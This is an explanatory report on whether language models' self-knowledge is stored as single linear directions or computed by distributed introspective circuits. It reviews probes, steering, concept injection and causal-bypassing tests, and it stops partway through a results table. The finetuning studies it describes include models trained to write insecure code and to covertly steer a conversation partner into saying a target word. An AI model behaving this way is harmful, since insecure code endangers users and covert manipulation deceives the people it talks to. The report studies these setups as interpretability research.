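# How language models represent their own properties: linear directions or distributed introspection

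## What are the two accounts of a model's self-knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When people ask a model about itself, some of its answers are correct. If developers finetune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to prefer risky gambles, it may describe itself as risk-seeking, although none of the examples contained such a description. A model may also correctly answer that it does not know something. In some experiments, a model has reported that someone altered its internal state while it was processing the question. Researchers call all of these cases self-knowledge. They usually mean that the model carries information about itself and can use it, for instance in a self-report (its answer to a question about itself), and this does not imply that the model is conscious.

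Correct self-reports are weak evidence of self-knowledge on their own. Language models learn from text in which people often describe their own thoughts, and Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this text shows a model how to act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activity while it answers, and they have arrived at two accounts. In the first, a piece of self-knowledge is a single direction in the space of the model's internal states, which an experimenter can read off, add or remove. In the second, many parts of the network compute the self-report together, by monitoring the model's own processing or by running it again.

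### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms that most later work uses. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream carries information between layers but does no computing itself. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The MLP applies a non-linear function to the stream at each token separately. In this report, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one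 token.

Because the stream is a sum, we can measure how much of a given vector it contains. A linear direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which a property is read or changed. As a simplified example, suppose activations had only three numbers and the current one is x = (2, 1, 3). Let the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, stand for "inclined to take risks". To project x onto v, multiply the matching entries and add the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Adding five times v to x gives (5, 5, 3), which raises the projection to 7. Subtracting twice v from x gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), which lowers the projection to zero.

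Most of the tools are variations on this arithmetic. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe in effect compares a projection with a threshold. Researchers add a steering vector to activations to change the model's behavior, and they often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Ablation removes a component or a direction, or resets it to a neutral value such as its mean, to see what depends on it. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats patching and ablation as two forms of one causal test, which sets an internal quantity to a new value, holds everything else fixed, and measures how much the output changes.

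LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of finetuning that freezes the model's weight matrix W and trains only a small addition to it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the adapted layer's output as (W + (α/r)BA)x, where x is the input, A and B are thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. At rank 1, the smallest possible, A has a single row and B a single column, so A turns the input into one number, which sets how much of the fixed vector B the layer adds to its output. Rank-1 finetuning therefore resembles adding a steering vector, except that the amount added depends on the input.

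A transcoder helps researchers interpret MLP layers, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It is a separate, sparse model that imitates an MLP layer. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes it as a learned dictionary that maps a component's input to its output. Only a few of its units, called transcoder features, are active on any given token, which makes them easier to interpret.

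### What there is for a model to know about itself

The risk-seeking model, the model that admits ignorance and the model that reports tampering have different things to report.

A learned disposition, such as a taste for gambles or a habit of writing insecure code, is stored in the weights and stays the same from one conversation to the next. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe such a disposition without having been trained on descriptions of it. Bozoukov and colleagues, extending earlier work by Jan Betley and colleagues, put questions like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" to a model finetuned to write insecure code.

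Epistemic states concern what the model knows and how sure it is. Some are standing, such as whether the model has learned anything about a certain footballer, and others are current, such as how likely its present answer is to be right. These states change with the question. A model's mechanism for judging whether it knows something can be separate from its mechanism for recalling it. Lindsey cites a case study in which the two appeared to operate separately.

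Momentary internal events happen during a single pass through the network and do not change the weights. The standard example is concept injection, in which an experimenter adds the steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. Reporting that something was injected counts as detection, and naming the concept counts as identification.

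A single mechanism is unlikely to serve all of these. A disposition is constant, so a constant vector might be enough to represent it. An injected concept is unusual only relative to what the activations would have been without it, and that depends on the prompt. Lindsey prefers to use "introspection" only for access to current internal states, and "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for a model's knowledge of how it would behave. This report also uses "self-knowledge" as the broader term.

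### The linear account and the distributed account

Bozoukov and colleagues make the boldest statement of the linear account, that behavioural self-awareness emerges as a "domain-specific, linear feature". In its strongest form, the claim is that each self-property has a vector at some layer. Projecting the model's activations onto this vector shows whether the model has the property, adding the vector makes the model describe itself accordingly, and removing it stops that self-description. The claim is also that nothing else in the network is specifically about the self. On this view, the risk vector makes the model choose gambles when offered them and say "risk" when asked about itself, and the second effect needs no more explanation than the first. The main support is that a single vector can produce accurate self-description in finetuned models.

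Bozoukov and colleagues found separate, domain-specific vectors for risky decisions and for insecure code. They do not argue for a single general direction of self-awareness.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest statement of the distributed account, tracing a circuit for detecting injected concepts and describing it as "distributed, multi-stage nonlinear computation". In its full form, the claim is that an accurate self-report requires the network to compute something about its own state, such as whether that state fits the context, and that no single direction is enough to read, induce or abolish the result. A different version concerns a model's knowledge of how it would behave. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as latent reasoning over the model's own policy (the rule by which it turns a context into probabilities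 for its next output) and attributes it to attention spreading out. In this version, the network could work out internally what it would answer and then report on that, without needing a monitor.

Stated like this the accounts look like rivals, but "distributed" covers at least three claims, and people run them together.

The distributed account can include three separate claims. The first is that a property may depend on many directions, possibly all in one layer, so that changing any one of them only partly changes the self-report. The second is that the computation may need several layers or parts of layers in sequence, with early ones gathering evidence and later ones determining the answer. This could be true even if each part passed a single number along a single direction to the next. The third is that a model may use unrelated mechanisms for different self-reports, even if each mechanism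 is simple. Macar and colleagues argue for all three in the case of injected concepts, where detection draws on many directions, runs through successive layers, and is largely separate from identification.

A defender of the linear account can accept the claim about mechanisms, since two unrelated vectors for two learned habits are already an example of it. The claim is also close to Lindsey's view. Lindsey writes that a model could in principle keep a global representation of its "thoughts" and answer arbitrary questions about them, but the experiments give no evidence of this. The "most prosaic explanation" is that several different circuits each support one narrow ability, with some perhaps reusing mechanisms that developed for other purposes. Evidence against a single self-knowledge direction is therefore not yet evidence for a general ability to introspect.

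### Stored, read out, computed

"Linear" is also ambiguous. It can describe how a network stores a property, how an observer or a later layer reads it out, or how the network computes it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear storage from linear readout. Storage is linear if the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Readout is linear if a projection recovers the strength. The vectors for storing and reading a feature can differ. Suppose a network's activations have two numbers, and it stores risk-taking along (1, 0) and confidence along (1, 1). With risk-taking at 2 and confidence at 3, the activation is (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3). Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 5, which is wrong because it includes the 3 from confidence. Projecting onto (1, −1) gives the correct value,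 2. An experimenter should therefore add (1, 0) to raise risk-taking alone, but project onto (1, −1) to measure it.

Linear storage does not guarantee a good linear readout either. Suppose a layer stores m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Garg and colleagues cite the classical result that a non-linear decoder can recover the features from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. They prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, which grows almost with the square of k, and that on the order of k² log m is enough. A layer can therefore have room to store a property linearly but be too small for linear probes to read all the layer's features accurately.

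A network can compute a property non-linearly even if it stores the property along a direction that a linear probe can read. For example, a detector might need to respond when the projection p onto some direction is far from zero on either side. A linear readout can't do this, because it gives opposite answers for +4 and −4. Two MLP neurons can do it with the common function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, since ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) equals 4 in both cases. The MLP can then add this result to the residual stream along a new direction, where a linear probe will find it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about models generally, that features may be directions but non-linear functions remain crucial to how the network works. For self-knowledge, this means that a linear probe can succeed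 on a model that also uses a multi-stage circuit.

The fact that many other features are linear also does not show that self-knowledge is. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks represent features as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version (all features) from a weak one (some features). Days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, but showing that one feature is linear does not show that another is. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. For example, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces did rather poorly, while probes for "my piece"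 and "your piece" were almost perfect. A theoretical result unites measuring a feature with a probe and changing it with a steering vector, but Lee and colleagues note that it applies only to the last layer, and much of the work on self-reports intervenes in the middle ones.

### Introspection, privileged access and second-order processes

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Lindsey's definition is stricter and has four criteria.

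- **Accuracy.** The description is true of the model.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on what it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training text said so is accurate and ungrounded.
- **Internality.** The causal path does not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that rereads its last few sentences and infers that something is making it obsessed with bread fails here.
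- **Metacognitive representation.** The model has internally registered the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. If stimulation simply pushes the model towards the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet, and Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated it directly. It also poses a problem for the strong linear account as an account of introspection. A vector might make a model both choose gambles and call itself risk-seeking. The model's report would be accurate, would change if someone removed the vector, and need not depend on any earlier output. But the vector may only make risk-related words more likely everywhere, including in self-descriptions.

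Internality is related to an older philosophical idea, privileged access. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or your words. For language models, privileged access means information about a model that it can use and that an observer of its inputs and outputs cannot equally obtain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) counts access to a quantity as privileged if an outside observer who has only the texts cannot reliably recover it, and the model can because its internal states encode it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's process must be more reliable than any that a third party could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. The paper argues against the lightweight definition with the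 example of someone whose temperature is taken while they sleep. Shown the thermometer on waking, they can correctly say whether they have a fever, and a causal process links the fever to the report, yet nobody would call this introspection.

Whether a model's self-knowledge is privileged depends largely on what an outside observer is allowed to do. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's learned preferences can be hidden from someone who sees a single conversation but visible to someone who can sample thousands of its choices. Knowledge of dispositions is therefore privileged, if at all, only relative to an observer with limited access. Someone who reads only the prompt can't see an injected concept either, because it doesn't appear there.

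Singh and colleagues hold that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Every computation in a transformer uses internal states, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. They also require a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. Every layer takes the output of earlier layers as input, but that alone does not make it second-order, because the input must represent the other computation. They compare this to programming languages, where an ordinary program uses the values in memory, while a "reflective" one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length exceeds some threshold would have privileged access and could be very reliable without representing the alteration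 as an alteration.

This requirement is separate from the dispute between the two accounts. A circuit with thousands of parts may be a more elaborate version of the threshold rule, and a genuine representation of the model's own state could, once computed, lie along a single direction.

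## What evidence would tell the two accounts apart?

Under both accounts, a model can answer correctly about itself and a linear probe can predict its answer. To tell the accounts apart, experimenters have to make changes to the model's activations for which the two predict different results. Toy models whose activations have two or three numbers instead of several thousand are enough to work out these predictions and to show how a test can mislead. Concept injection is the easiest case to start with because the experimenters know exactly what they added.

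### Opposite directions

Suppose the linear account is right about how a model detects an injected concept. At the layer of the injection there is then a direction w and a threshold t, and the model answers "yes" when the projection w·h of its activation h exceeds t. Without an injection the activation is h₀, and since the model correctly answers "no", w·h₀ is below t. An experimenter injects a vector v on one trial and its opposite, −v, on another. If the model answered "yes" both times, two inequalities would hold:

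w·(h₀ + v) = w·h₀ + w·v > t

w·(h₀ − v) = w·h₀ − w·v > t

If the detector responded to both v and −v, then w·(h₀ + v) > t and w·(h₀ − v) > t. Adding these inequalities gives 2(w·h₀) > 2t, so w·h₀ > t, which contradicts w·h₀ being below t. A detector of this kind can therefore respond to v or to −v, but not both.

The derivation holds for any choice of w, so experimenters don't have to find w first. A single pair of opposite vectors that both trigger detection rules out every rule of this form. The argument also applies to real models, which answer with probabilities. At least one of the two vectors fails to raise w·h, so if the chance of a "yes" rises with w·h, that vector can't raise the chance above the model's false-alarm rate. Macar and colleagues ran the test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* with differences between concept vectors, A − B and B − A, and for some pairs both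 triggered detection.

Such a result rules out a one-sided threshold but not a detector that uses a single direction w, since a pair of ReLU neurons can respond to both high and low projections onto w. To rule out that detector too, an experimenter could inject vectors in every direction within a plane. Every plane contains a direction perpendicular to w, and a detector that uses only w would miss an injection along it.

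A linear readout can also answer "yes" to two opposite injections, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, and rescaling is not linear. Suppose h₀ is (−2, 0) and the model reads the first number after rescaling to length 1, which gives −1. Adding either (0, 2) or (0, −2) leaves the first number unchanged but makes the vector longer, so the reading rises to about −0.71. If the model answers "yes" to any reading above −0.9, it answers "yes" in both cases. The injection has only weakened the default "no" by lengthening the vector, so the model has not detected the concept.

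Random vectors of the same length would disturb the model's activations equally, so they can test whether the size of the disturbance explains the result. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model which token it was, with "none" as a possible answer. When they injected random vectors of matching length, the models found the right token less often than chance. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain their success with real concepts.

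### Swaps

Another test swaps parts of two injected vectors. Let A be a concept vector that the model detects and B one that it misses. Each is the sum of a component along w and a remainder perpendicular to w, which does not affect w·h. If detection depends only on w, replacing A's component along w with B's should prevent detection, while replacing A's remainder with B's should change nothing. If detection depends on many directions, both swaps should have some effect.

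This test, unlike the one with opposite vectors, depends on knowing w. Suppose the true w is (0.6, 0.8), the threshold is 4 and h₀ is zero. The model notices A = (5, 5), which scores 7, and misses B = (1, 1), which scores 1.4. The experimenter wrongly believes that w is (1, 0). Replacing A's supposed component with B's gives (1, 5), which scores 4.6, so the model still notices it. Replacing A's supposed remainder with B's gives (5, 1), which scores 3.8, so the model misses it. The detector is linear but fails both predictions, because most of the true w was in what the experimenter took for the remainder.

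Errors like this are easy to make because experimenters often estimate w by subtracting the average of the undetected vectors from the average of the detected ones. If concept vectors have a bell-shaped spread that is three times as wide along the first axis as along the second, this difference points roughly along (5.4, 0.8), which is close to (1, 0) even though w is (0.6, 0.8). Macar and colleagues used such a difference, and it was nearly parallel (cosine 0.97) to the direction along which their concept vectors vary most. They got similar results with a direction from a regression, which is some reassurance. Still, each swap in their experiment had part of the effect, which could mean that the detector is distributed or that the estimate of w is poor, so the test with opposite vectors is stronger evidence.

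### Why the layer matters

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, all zero until an experimenter adds 1 to one of them or subtracts 1 from it. This gives six possible perturbations in three opposite pairs. As derived above, a linear probe that classifies (0, 0, 0) correctly can detect at most one perturbation in each pair, so it misses at least three of the six. Subtracting averages does even worse, because the six perturbed activations average to (0, 0, 0), the same as the unperturbed activation, so the difference is zero and gives no direction.

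The next layer can use six ReLU neurons to compute the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃|, which is 1 for every perturbation and 0 otherwise. If the layer writes this number into the residual stream along a new direction u, a probe on u is always right. Adding u to an unperturbed run makes the model report a perturbation, and removing u from a perturbed run stops the report. The network therefore passes the main tests of the linear account at this layer, although no linear rule could have separated perturbed from unperturbed runs one layer earlier.

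Macar and colleagues describe a circuit that works roughly this way. Each early feature responds more strongly the further the activation moves in its preferred direction. Together, the early features suppress later features that are most active when there is no injection.

Whichever account is right, every yes-or-no self-report ends with a linear readout. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" is the difference between two output scores, each computed by projecting the final, rescaled residual stream onto a fixed vector. The readout may appear well before the end. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that applying the final projection to intermediate activations often yields something close to the next-token probabilities. A probe in a middle layer may therefore detect an answer the model has already computed. Zou and colleagues found that trials ending in "none" and trials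 ending in a reported position already separate along one direction in the middle layers, then looked for the components that produce the separation.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied a direction that separates Chinese from English text in several open models. In one small model that was writing Chinese, removing the component along this direction from early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters close to its usual 0.89. Removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 0.18. Someone who tried only an early layer would have concluded that the direction has no effect. For self-knowledge, the linear account is interesting only if it holds at the layer where the relevant information enters, or soon after.

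### Decodable is not used

A probe shows that an observer could work out a property from the activations, not that the model does so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, and that later layers may never use the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features read by a truth probe with those that affect the model's answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into many separate features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe reads them and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features used only by the probe flipped 6%, and removing random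 features flipped 1%.

A model can also use information that probes struggle to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a vision model that counts objects, changing middle-layer activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count at those positions, but changing the activations had little effect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of self-knowledge.

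Control labels help show what a probe has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang give each word a random label and train a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorizing them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus the second probe's accuracy on the random labels. If these accuracies are 0.92 and 0.88, for example, selectivity is only 0.04, and most of the probe's apparent success may come from memorization. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

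When testing for self-knowledge, the main worry is usually that a probe relies on a shortcut in the prompt. If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, a probe could predict its confidence quite well from the topic alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut, a state's position in the text, by shuffling the true labels among states at the same position. A probe that uses only position does no better than this control, and all 50 probes at the main layers did better. Shuffling confidence labels within each topic would control for topic in the same way.

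Control labels also have limits, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped sharply when the experimenters switched to a randomly initialized model.

An experimenter has to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information that a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes that information and measures how the model's behavior changes. This method also needs a good estimate of where the information is. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared an older removal method with mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise. In two of three cases with the older method, removing random directions hurt performance on the model's main task more than removing the target property did, which never happened with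 the more precise methods.

### What adding and removing vectors can't settle

Any large vector disturbs a model, so experimenters compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In Srivastav's experiment, the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector. A single random vector is a weak baseline because a random direction can also shift behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports one that shifted the measured behavior by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used eight random directions per model and counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' mean.

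A vector can also act on the form of the answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a large average steering effect with the original answer encoding and none when the encoding was reversed. If the vector had acted only on the concept, the effect would have survived the reversal. This is a particular problem for self-reports, where "yes" is often the answer of interest. Experimenters can reword the question so that "no" means there was an injection, or avoid "yes" and "no" altogether, as Zou and colleagues did with their ten positions.

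Patching a single direction can create an effect through a path that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a three-unit network. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit is disconnected. Input 1 gives units (1, 0, 1) and output 1, while input 5 gives units (5, 0, 5) and output 5. Suppose we run the network on input 1, but replace the component along the diagonal between the first two units with its value from the run on input 5. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by using variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, which is normally zero. The result could wrongly suggest that the diagonal normally carries the input to the output.

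One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. Here, the second patch has no effect. Another check is to patch the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching a misleading direction in a real MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. This comparison is not decisive either, because a direction that had passed other checks also had a larger effect than the whole state.

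Adding a vector tests whether it is sufficient for a self-report, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The strong linear account predicts that the vector is both. If a report needs two vectors, each is necessary but can't produce the report alone. If either vector can trigger the report, removing just one won't prevent it. Kocielnik and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among vectors that change how a model describes its own taste for risk. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people kept an average of 72% of their effect after the experimenters removed what those vectors shared with one other group. They kept 7% when the experimenters removed what they shared with all the other groups that change self-reports.

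Removal tests are also harder to interpret when a model has a default response. Srivastav interprets the drop in Chinese after removal as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this direction to represent language at all. Many models also deny by default that anyone has tampered with them. If removing a component turns "yes" into "no", the component may have carried the evidence of tampering, or removing it may just have restored the default. Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, between injected and clean runs. Copying the outputs of 32 heads from an injected run into a clean one made models report a position more often, and copying clean outputs into an injected run made them answer "none" more often. They selected the 32 heads separately for each test, so the heads that can produce a report may not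 be the same ones that can suppress it.

Steering also fails often. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets about a model's behavior and personality. Vectors that worked on average could have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. They were more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and when the two sets of examples were well separated along the vector. By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relation across 50 behaviors between how large the separation was and how well steering worked. Braun suggests that vectors fail where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. That would favor the distributed account, but a bad choice of layer or training prompts could produce the same failure.

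Success with a vector doesn't show that the property *is* that vector either. Braun used seven types of prompt to obtain vectors, which pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Experimenters can also test whether a vector transfers. The linear account predicts that a vector for risk will work under new wordings and in new tasks about risk. It need not work for insecure code, since the account allows a separate vector for each domain. Poor transfer within a domain is stronger evidence against the account. Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from a model's own choices in a gambling task, and these kept only 7% of their effect in a second gambling task. The vectors may represent how to play one game more than a taste for risk.

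### Causally effective is not about the self

Even a vector that passes all these tests may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests that finetuning on risky choices pushes the model towards a general concept it already had, which circuits for many tasks use. A vector that does this would change both the model's choices and its self-descriptions. Similarly, a drink can make people bolder and more inclined to call themselves bold without their noticing any change.

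A model's choices and self-descriptions could agree for at least three reasons. Training may have two separate effects, one on the choices and one on the descriptions. Betley and colleagues raised this possibility about their own finetuned models, describing "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in Morris and Plunkett, 2025, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*). Training may instead create a single risk vector that influences both. Or the description may depend on the choice process itself, because the model monitors that process or runs it again.

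An experimenter can separate these cases by blocking the model's risky choices. Suppose the risk vector has strength g = 2, a later component multiplies g by k, which is normally 1, and the model gambles if the result exceeds 1. Setting k to 0 makes the model always play safe. It will still call itself risk-seeking if its self-description depends directly on g, but it will call itself cautious if the description depends on the choice process. If training left two traces, the model would still call itself risk-seeking even if the experimenter removed g altogether.

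Another way to separate the two accounts is to ask the model about others. A vector that makes risk-related words more likely everywhere should also make the model describe its user, or a character in a story, as a risk-taker. If only the model's descriptions of itself change, the vector is at least tied to the model as the subject being described, but this would not be enough to show the second-order process that Singh and colleagues require.

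Kocielnik and colleagues looked for a shared cause of this kind in four open models and mostly failed to find one. Vectors built from descriptions of personality or risk-taking changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed their gambling in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed gambling in all 16 combinations but had only weak effects on the questionnaires. Vectors built from instructions to take risks changed both, but kept only 32% of their effect on gambling once the researchers removed cues such as a preference for large numbers. The researchers could also make a model act more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round, by combining a vector for choices with a reversed one for self-description.

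This is strong evidence against assuming that one risk vector always drives both. It doesn't show that the models represent themselves, because a vector that changes questionnaire answers could be making the models sound like a certain kind of person. Also, no one had finetuned these models to take risks, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that such training may strengthen the link.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a more direct measure. It scores how much each part of a finetuned model's added weights contributes to the model's choices and to its self-reports, then compares the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported their preferences accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. The ranges overlap, so the measure distinguishes the two groups better than it classifies individual models. High similarity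 is evidence against separate traces for choices and self-reports, but a single vector that feeds both would also produce it, so the measure can't establish that a model monitors itself.

Morris and Plunkett call the general problem causal bypassing: an intervention changes an internal state and also produces an accurate report of it, by a path that doesn't run through the state. They recommend interventions that are very unlikely to do this, and concept injection is their best example. A vector for "all caps" has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it should not directly make a model report one. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, since the vector itself makes the word more likely. A commenter replied that the vector might push the model toward mentioning the concept, and that answering "yes" gives it a chance to do so. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the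 model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, and got similar results. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule out subtler versions of it.

### Predictions of the two accounts

| Test | Linear account | Distributed account | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject v and −v | At most one raises detection above the false-alarm rate | Both can | Rescaling dilutes a default "no"; a two-sided rule can use one direction |
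| Swap the component along w, or the remainder | The component flips the outcome and the remainder does nothing | Each swap has part of the effect | A poor estimate of w |
| Probe each layer | A linear probe succeeds where the information enters | A linear probe may succeed only after several layers | Every yes-or-no answer ends in a linear readout |
| Add or remove one vector | Adding it produces the self-report and removing it stops the report | Partial effects, with other routes compensating | Default answers, dormant paths and unreliable steering |
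| Block the choices but leave the vector in place | The self-description stays the same | The self-description changes if the model monitors or re-runs its choices | Blocking may also disturb the report |
| Ask about the model and about others | Descriptions of both shift | Only the model's description of itself need shift | A vector can mark the subject without any monitoring |
| Change the wording, task or domain | The vector transfers within a domain, but not necessarily beyond it | Transfer depends on which stages the tasks share | A shared answer format can look like transfer |

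## Can a single vector make a model describe its own learned behaviour?

The best evidence for the linear account comes from models that researchers have finetuned to behave in some unusual way, using examples that show the behaviour but don't describe it. If a model then describes the behaviour correctly, researchers can look for the smallest change to its activations that produces the same description, which in several cases is a single vector.

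### Training on choices, code and a word game

Jan Betley and colleagues designed the tasks that most of this work uses. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), they finetuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on three kinds of behavior.

The training set for risky choices has multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option. One question offers a choice between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a single letter, and nothing in the examples labels either option as risky. Betley and colleagues then asked the model how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, and Lindsey quotes its answer as "Risk-seeking".

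A model trained to answer programming requests with code that contains security flaws can state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

The third task is a game called Make Me Say. The model talks to another player and tries to get them to say a target word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. It wins if the other player says the word and can't work out afterwards which word was the target. After training on such conversations, the model has to answer questions about its aim, for example which of ten listed words it wants the user to say.

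Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model uses a fact it picked up from many training examples, though no single example or prompt states it. Training rewarded the right letters, code and dialogue, so the ability to describe them was a by-product.

### The finetuning mostly adds one vector

Wang and colleagues repeated the risky-choice experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLP layers, either throughout the model or at a single layer. One adapter at layer 22 produced correct self-reports about as well as adapters at every layer.

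They then measured what this adapter adds to the MLP's output. They ran the model with and without the adapter on two texts, a training question about gambling and an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet, and subtracted one output from the other at each text's last 20 tokens. This gave 40 difference vectors, or 780 pairs, and nearly all pairs had a cosine close to 1 or −1. A rank-64 adapter can write along 64 independent directions, but this one used almost only one, which was the same for both texts.

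Cosine similarity doesn't measure length, and Wang and colleagues ignored its sign, so the adapter could still have added different amounts on different tokens. They therefore tried replacing the adapter with constant vectors. They extracted some from the adapter, by averaging the differences or taking their first principal component, and trained others from scratch on the same choices, with all the model's weights frozen. On the risk questions, the trained vectors did at least as well as the LoRA adapters.

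The trained vector is not unique, however. *Interim Research Report*, an earlier account of the Gemma experiments on the forum LessWrong, gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between a trained vector for safe choices and one extracted from the adapter. Wang and colleagues also trained vectors for a different task, in which the model must identify a numerical function from its inputs and outputs. Five runs with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. Wang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the risk vectors.

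Bozoukov and colleagues extended the work to insecure code and Make Me Say, with a different open model for each task. They compared a rank-1 adapter at one layer with a larger adapter throughout the model, and then replaced the rank-1 adapter with two kinds of vector. For the first, they subtracted the activations of the original model from those of the finetuned one at the last 20 tokens and took the first principal component:

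Δhᵢ = h_LoRA,i − h_base,i

v = PCA₁({Δh₁, …, Δh₂₀})

h_steered = h_base + αv

The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If the differences were (3, 4), (6, 8) and (1.5, 2), it would be (0.6, 0.8), because all three lie along that line. The constant α sets how much of this direction to add.

For the second kind, they searched for the vector v that makes the desired completions Y₊ from the training set most probable after the prompts X. This means minimizing

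L(v) = −log P(Y₊ | X; v)

The scores below are the share of answers that count as correct self-descriptions.

| Adapter or vector | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say ("ring") | Make Me Say ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
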